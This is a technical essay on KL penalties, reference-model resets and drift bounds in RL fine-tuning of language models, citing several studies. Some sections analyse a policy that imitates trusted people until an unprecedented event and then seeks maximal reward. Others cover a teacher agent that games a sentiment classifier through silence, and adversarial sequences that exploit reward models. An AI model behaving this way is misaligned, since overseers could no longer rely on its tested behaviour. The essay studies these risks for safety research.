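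A fixed reference model should slow training somewhat. At the exponential tilt, r − β · log(π/π₀) is the same for every output, so making any output more likely no longer improves the penalized reward. A developer who wants to limit drift would consider this a success, though it would look like a stalled run to one who wants a higher score.

But with β = 0.0001, the R/β limit is too high for this to be the whole explanation. GRPO could also make the KL term look large much sooner, because it subtracts the group's average reward. This keeps the reward part of the loss near zero even when the model is learning a lot from it, so the KL term can make up most of the loss without contributing most of the gradient.

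The KL estimator could also matter. *Scaling Up RL* gives the k3 formula, which grows with π₀(y)/π(y). If the model samples a token that is a million times less likely under the current model than under the reference, k3 is about a million. Multiplied by β, that comes to about 100, whereas the largest normalized reward in a group of 16 is 3.9. Averaging over a batch reduces the effect of such a token, but a few of them can still make the logged KL jump. The jumps the NVIDIA team saw may therefore overstate the change in average drift.

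The clearest evidence for resets comes from early in the project. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on a set of competitive programming problems fell sharply. When they reset and resumed with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. However, every reset also restarted the optimizer, which scales each step using running averages of past gradients. Old averages can destabilize training on their own, and no run reset only the reference or only the optimizer. Around later resets, the team also added data, changed the reward, doubled the number of samples per prompt and lengthened the context window.

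The final model gained 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. These scores don't show how much of the total drift was necessary, and the published KL curves measure only the distance from the latest reference model.

The team did not want to drop the penalty. In a separate test, training without it (β = 0) made the model's outputs much less varied early on, and a small penalty (β = 0.0001) lessened this effect. They suggest that dropping the penalty suits base models that have had no fine-tuning, whereas their model could already write coherent reasoning, so training could erode more of its existing ability.

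### A practitioner's case for keeping the base reference

Verma (2026) gives the opposite advice in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a field guide to training on one or a few GPUs. If the reference is there to preserve the base model's abilities, Verma prefers to keep it fixed and either strengthen the penalty or stop earlier, because refreshing the reference weakens the anchor. The advice addresses a failure the book calls "reference drift", in which the training reward rises, the KL from the reference climbs without limit, and scores on held-out tasks fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001.

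The chapter is not consistent about this. Its table lists a reference that was never refreshed as one possible cause of rising KL, and its closing summary recommends a refresh about every 100 steps but omits the warning. A refresh would reset the KL to zero without changing the model. If the KL had risen because the model was exploiting the reward, the refresh would hide the sign of the problem and make the drifted model the new reference.

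Verma ties several other failures in the catalogue to particular runs, but gives little evidence for the entry on reference drift, which names no run or model and shows no curve. The closest experiment in the book is a pair of runs that trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. With plain GRPO, the entropy of the model's outputs fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps. The second run added a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and a new clipping rule, and entropy held at about 0.28. Verma says this was a bundle of fixes, not a controlled test, and credits the clipping rule with most of the improvement.

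The recommended minimum is also far too weak to guarantee what the book calls for. With R = 1 and β = 0.001, the limit on drift is 1,000 nats. Verma suggests treating a KL of about 0.5 as an alarm, which is only 250 nats over a 500-token output even if it means 0.5 nats per token. The book also warns that the k3 loss barely regularizes at a reasonable β, and says its own runs used whatever KL code the library provided. A threshold drawn from those runs might not carry over to code that applies the correct gradient.

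Verma has better data on the out-of-domain losses that worried Xiong and colleagues. After 200 steps of GRPO training that updated all its weights, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 91.7% to 93.8% on GSM8K and from about 78% to 79% on MATH problems. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, its accuracy rose from 10% to 20% when it answered directly and always chose the most likely next token. But when it could reason at length before answering, its accuracy on the same problems fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, averaged over three runs of the test. Training that updated only a small set of added weights caused no such drop.

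### What recent recipes do

Developers of recent training recipes have mostly moved away from a constant penalty toward a frozen base model.

| Recipe | KL penalty |
|---|---|
| GLM-5, TMax, *DeepTool* | None |
| *ReToolSQL* | Reduced in stages, then none after 80 steps |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | β = 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps |
| *Scaling Up RL* | β = 0.0001, reference reset when progress stalls |
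| Zhu and colleagues | One penalty toward the pretrained model and one toward a moving average |

Ackermann and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty. They list Kimi K2 among the recipes that kept it, but Lambert lists Kimi K2 among those that did not. The disagreement may be about whether a penalty for diverging from the model that generated the batch counts as a KL penalty, since it needs no separate reference model.

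Of the recipes in the table, only Zhu and colleagues' keeps a penalty toward the original model throughout training, and it trains an image generator. Their method also learns from the log ratio between the current model and a second, moving reference. That ratio becomes noisy if the reference is too far from the current model, but if the reference follows too closely, the ratio shrinks toward zero and training becomes unstable. They therefore update the reference slowly, generate images from a separate copy that follows the current model more closely, and rely on the penalty toward the pretrained model to limit long-run drift. In their tests, strengthening this penalty generally gave better-looking images but slowed training.

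### The missing comparison of total drift

None of these experiments plots total drift round by round for a fixed and an updated reference at the same β. Xiong and colleagues used the same β for both but compared accuracy, not drift. Ackermann and colleagues measured divergence from the initial model, but they plotted it against quality, and their fixed and reset runs used different penalty strengths. *Scaling Up RL* restarts its divergence measurement at every reset, so it doesn't show total drift.

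A direct test would need three runs of T rounds with the same reward, data and optimizer settings: an updated reference at β, a fixed reference at β, and a fixed reference at β/T. Restarting the optimizer at the same points in all three would remove the confound in the NVIDIA experiment. Comparing the two runs at β would show how much drift the fixed reference prevents. Comparing the updated reference with the fixed one at β/T would show whether updating does anything besides weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues' schedule suggests that it does, at least for summary quality.

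The fixed-reference run at β would also test the bound. Drift in that run should level off and stay below R/β. Measured drift above R/β would mean that one of the bound's conditions had failed or that the measurement was wrong.

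## Does staying within the cap keep rare harmful behaviour rare?

Harmful behaviour that is rare in the base model stays rare if the cap limits density ratios on every prompt. A cap on average KL divergence gives much less protection against increases in rare behaviour. Neither cap corrects the base model's own errors. If the base model gives a harmful action more probability than the people it imitates would, staying close to a frozen copy of that model preserves the error.

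### Why rare behaviour is expensive

Making a rare output common requires a large divergence from the original model. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one half takes at least 6.2 nats. With β = 0.217, the penalty for that is 1.35, which is more than the full reward range of 1, so no gain in reward can offset it. An output that has zero probability under the original model still has zero probability as long as the divergence is finite.

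Other ways of measuring distance lack this property. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. A limit of 0.1 on that distance lets a model produce an output 10% of the time when the base model would produce it one time in a trillion. The same change amounts to a KL divergence of 2.4 nats. They prove that under a total variation limit, an optimal agent makes only the reward-maximizing actions more likely, even if the base model copies a trusted person perfectly. They conclude that KL divergence is the better choice for safety.

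The density ratio gives a stronger argument. With a frozen anchor and β = 0.217, Taylor's cost guarantee for q = 0.01 applies to an exact tilt in every round. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the original model then has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, whereas a limit of 4.61 nats on the divergence alone would let it happen 38% of the time. A system that writes a million outputs a day could still go from one such event a day to a hundred.

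This argument depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that the base model rarely causes harm wherever people will use its successors, that the rewards have a known range, and that the limit holds on each prompt.

### When the base model imitates trusted people

An imitator trained on records of what people did must also predict what they would do in situations the records don't cover. If it predicts carefully, it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit this probability to earn nearly the highest possible reward with little KL divergence from the imitator.

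The proof uses an idealized imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the recorded behaviour. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. As data come in, programs that predict well gain weight. The imitator's forecast is the weighted average of every program's forecast.

For any program that predicts the trusted people well, there is a second program that copies it until some event E first happens and then pursues near-maximal reward. Describing the second program takes only Δ more bits, to specify E, the reward, a search for a good policy, and a number that sets how much reward is enough. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's.

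The two programs make identical predictions until E occurs, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. When E occurs, programs of the second type still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. That policy's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ · log 2 nats over the agent's whole remaining lifetime. For Δ = 20, this bound is 13.9 nats. The policy's divergence from the trusted people could still be infinite, as in the earlier counterexample to the triangle inequality.

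A longer record barely helps. It affects the bound only through E, because unprecedented events get harder to describe as the record grows. But the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, "the first minute of 2040" takes few bits to describe, and it will be unprecedented when it arrives. An agent could imitate people until then and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

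The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it, and no real network is an ideal imitator. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires unsafe behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for very capable agents. The main reason for trusting π₀ is that people can inspect its outputs before the first round. The theorem still weakens that reason, because people can inspect outputs only in the situations they think to test.

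*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives another reason to doubt that the cap keeps harmful behaviour rare. A model trained to predict text may, on some prompts, predict what another AI system would write, possibly a malign one, without its developers realizing. If the original model does this, penalizing divergence from it would keep later models close to that system's behaviour on those prompts.

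### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model from 2023. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral's base model as the student. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference model for the teacher.

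A constant penalty per token did not work well for them. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevented learning. They instead built a network that kept the total divergence for each conversation within a fixed cap of 10 or 20 nats.

With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say almost nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256-token conversation and so produced more rewards. With a cap of 10 nats, it could not make the silence reliable or change the spacing, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats moving toward silence. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after several empty turns Mixtral itself predicts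 another, so further silence adds little divergence.

GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher is within 10 nats of Mixtral but probably more than 10 nats from the human writing that Mixtral imitates.

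They then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens without changing the budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The switch uses up divergence only once, so a longer conversation leaves more room for the behaviour that follows it. A per-token average would have made the longer conversations look closer to the base model.

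The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, and the agent amplified it while diverging little from the original model. But the theorem predicts that reward-seeking policies are simple because they seek reward, and silence earned reward here because of a quirk in the classifier. The harm was also mild, and the results come from six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

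### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base model. It keeps a set of the most credible explanations of the trusted people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation in the set assigns it. Suppose one explanation gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The pessimistic probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0. They add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

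If the true explanation is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the trusted people. Any limit on a later model's divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from those people. The same is true of density ratios, so a quantilizer's guarantee would also hold relative to the trusted people. The set contains the true explanation with probability at least 1 − δ if the cutoff for credibility is low enough.

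The main drawback is the human attention required. An earlier theorem guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking a human, added up over all time, have a finite sum. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The models in the set may also disagree so much that the imitator can hardly act. Nobody knows how to compute this set for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

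Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a related idea to models that already exist. Their algorithm draws an output from one of several models and is likely to accept it only if enough of the others give it a similar probability. After a set number of failed attempts, it returns nothing. With five models, at most ten attempts and the safest three as the benchmark, the chance of a harmful output is at most ten times the average for those three, even if nobody knows which three they are.

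This algorithm, too, may return nothing most of the time, because even harmless language models may rarely agree on the probability of a long text. The algorithm also doesn't help if all the models share a flaw, so models from successive rounds of one self-training loop would be a poor choice.

### Rewards with extreme errors

Suppose the reward used in training is the true value of an output plus an error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can have an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the base model is as close to zero as you like.

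Suppose the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for all t ≥ 1. Each row below describes a new model that produces outputs above some reward threshold more often, without otherwise changing the outputs' relative frequencies. Each change raises the average reward by about 15. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the new model's density to the base model's, averaged over the new model's outputs, minus 1.

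| Reward threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The higher the threshold, the less often the model has to exceed it, and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. With a light-tailed reward that exceeds t with probability exp(−t), the change in the second row would require a KL divergence of 9.9 nats instead of 0.15.

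If the extreme scores come from errors, the outputs' true value hardly improves. In the last row, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are as good as before, and the remaining one may be nonsensical or harmful. No value of β prevents this, because when the reward is heavy-tailed, the normalizing constant of the exponential tilt is infinite and the penalized objective has no maximum.

Filtering fails in a similar way when the reward's error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues show that the average true value of the outputs kept then returns to the base model's as the threshold keeps rising. A quantilizer with a very small q would be just as useless, but its limit on harm would still hold, because that limit doesn't depend on the reward.

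Bounding the reward prevents this. If no reward can exceed 10, an output that the model writes 1% of the time adds at most 0.1 to the average, even if its reward is far too high. The R/β limit also applies again, because the reward's range is known. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can introduce errors. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so clipping a trading agent's rewards would penalize a large loss and a ruinous one equally.

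Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty makes true value grow without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. They doubt that real errors are independent, and light tails alone aren't enough. In one of their counterexamples, the reward is right on average at every level of true value but noisy for middling outputs, so strong selection favours middling outputs that happen to be overrated over good ones.

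Their tests found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models. Scores for ordinary text from a chat model looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that scored 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but its log probability under that model was −1,340. Training the model to write this sequence 1% of the time would move it 13.35 nats from the original and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

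Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack a newer reward model with raw token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail. The attacked reward model's scores kept rising, while a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. A reward that looks light-tailed on ordinary samples can still have extreme values that are reached during training.

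### Penalties on large density ratios

In the table above, the chi-squared divergence grows as the KL divergence shrinks. It also limits how much reward a model can gain. If σ is the standard deviation of the base model's rewards, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] ≤ σ · √χ²(π‖π₀).

A chi-squared limit of 99, which matches a quantilizer with q = 0.01, therefore allows average reward to rise by at most about 10 standard deviations of the base model's reward, even with the heavy-tailed reward in the table. This bound holds whenever the base model's rewards have finite variance.

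*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) extends this to true reward. It assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation κ on the base model's behaviour. True reward is then certain to improve if the proxy rises by more than √((1 − κ²)·χ²) standard deviations, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base model. With κ = 0.9, the threshold is 4.3 standard deviations at a divergence of 99 and 0.44 at a divergence of 1.

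In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the choice of divergence made little difference. Training without a penalty reduced the true reward from the base model's 16.37 to 9.16, while the best KL and chi-squared penalties raised it to 16.81 and 16.94. Where the penalty was applied mattered more in a simulation of insulin dosing. Policies trained with either type of penalty on individual doses did slightly worse than the base policy, because small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Applying the penalty to the situations the policy reached, including glucose levels, cut the base policy's losses by about a third. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the distinction between penalizing actions and penalizing situations doesn't arise for single chat replies but will for agents that act over many turns.

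Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing KL divergence, which is the Rényi divergence of order 1, with a Rényi divergence of order 2 or higher. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. They prove that a fixed limit on a divergence of order 2 or higher, applied to every prompt, keeps the gain in reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. This class excludes power laws like the one in the table.

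In their main experiment, they raised the training reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the ranking of outputs but stretches the extremes. With the KL penalty, quality as scored by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with divergences of order 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. But they used β = 1 throughout, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same model, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. The 8th power also turns a reward of 3 into 6,561, which makes any fixed KL penalty very weak by comparison.

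These penalties also have a drawback. At order 2, the optimal model assigns zero probability to every output below some reward threshold, so it can lose good answers that the reward function scores too low. An exponential tilt makes such answers rarer but never removes them.

### When the average hides one prompt

An average divergence of 0.05 nats over 1,000 prompts is a total of 50 nats, all of which could come from a single prompt. On that prompt, the model could always write an output that the base model would produce once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts, while behaving exactly like the base model on the other 999. If that output is harmful, the average rate of harm rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

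The proof in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applies the earlier √(D/2) limit to each prompt and then averages over prompts, which loses information about individual prompts. An average divergence of 0.05 nats limits the average change to 16 percentage points, but the formula doesn't limit the change on a prompt with a divergence of 50 nats.

An exact tilt with a strong penalty can't produce this pattern, because no prompt can drift more than R/β nats. But it can happen when a controller adjusts β to reach a target for the average drift. Suppose that on 999 prompts all answers score the same, and that on one more prompt a single answer with a base probability of 10⁻²⁰ scores 1 while the rest score 0. With a target of 0.04 nats per prompt, the controller would lower β to about 0.02. The model would then give the rare answer 88% of the time, and that one prompt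 would account for all 40 nats of drift across the 1,000 prompts.

A limit of 0.05 nats on every prompt would rule this out, because a one-in-a-million output could then reach a probability of at most 0.64%. It would also stop the model from raising a 30% success rate on a problem above about 45%. A looser limit allows more learning but also more harm, so a limit on each prompt's density ratio protects better than one on its KL divergence.

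Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of prompts on which the model gets much worse. On a set of safety prompts with approved replies, they measure how far the log probability of each reply falls below its value under the reference model. They allow it to fall by more than 0.1 nats on at most 5% of the prompts, and correct a training step only when it would break this constraint. They report better results than seven existing defences when half of the training data was harmful.

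Training can't use a yes-or-no count directly, so they replace it with a smooth function. With their settings, this limits the average fall to 0.005 nats, counting any rise as zero. That limit is strict, but it applies only to the average, so one prompt could still fall by 5 nats in a set of 1,000, or by 25 nats in a set of 5,000, if no others fell.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead constrains each training example. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, constraints on the average made refusals of unsafe prompts more likely but left more variation between prompts. With a constraint on each example, 96.6% of the model's replies were harmless, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the pretrained model. Constraints on individual examples therefore don't have to cause much drift, at least for refusals. But developers can only apply them to prompts they already have, not to new ones.

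### What more rounds change

All of these failures can happen in a single round. Whether repetition makes them worse depends mostly on the anchor.

With a frozen anchor, more rounds don't loosen the limit, but they give training more chances to sample rare outputs that the limit permits. Suppose each round draws 64,000 samples, and one output in a billion triggers an extreme error in the reward. One round has a 0.006% chance of sampling such an output, and a thousand rounds have a 6% chance. Training can reinforce the output once it appears, and the penalty may do little to stop that if the reward has no maximum.

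With a moving anchor, each round's changes become part of the next reference, so an agent that has switched to some simple behaviour isn't penalized for that switch again. In the teacher experiment, a second budget of 10 nats, measured from the 10-nat model, might have been enough for reliable silence. An average limit of 0.05 nats per round could allow another 50 nats of divergence on the same prompt every round. The density limit also loosens, growing 100-fold each round at β = 0.217, so after three rounds it no longer restricts a one-in-a-million event.
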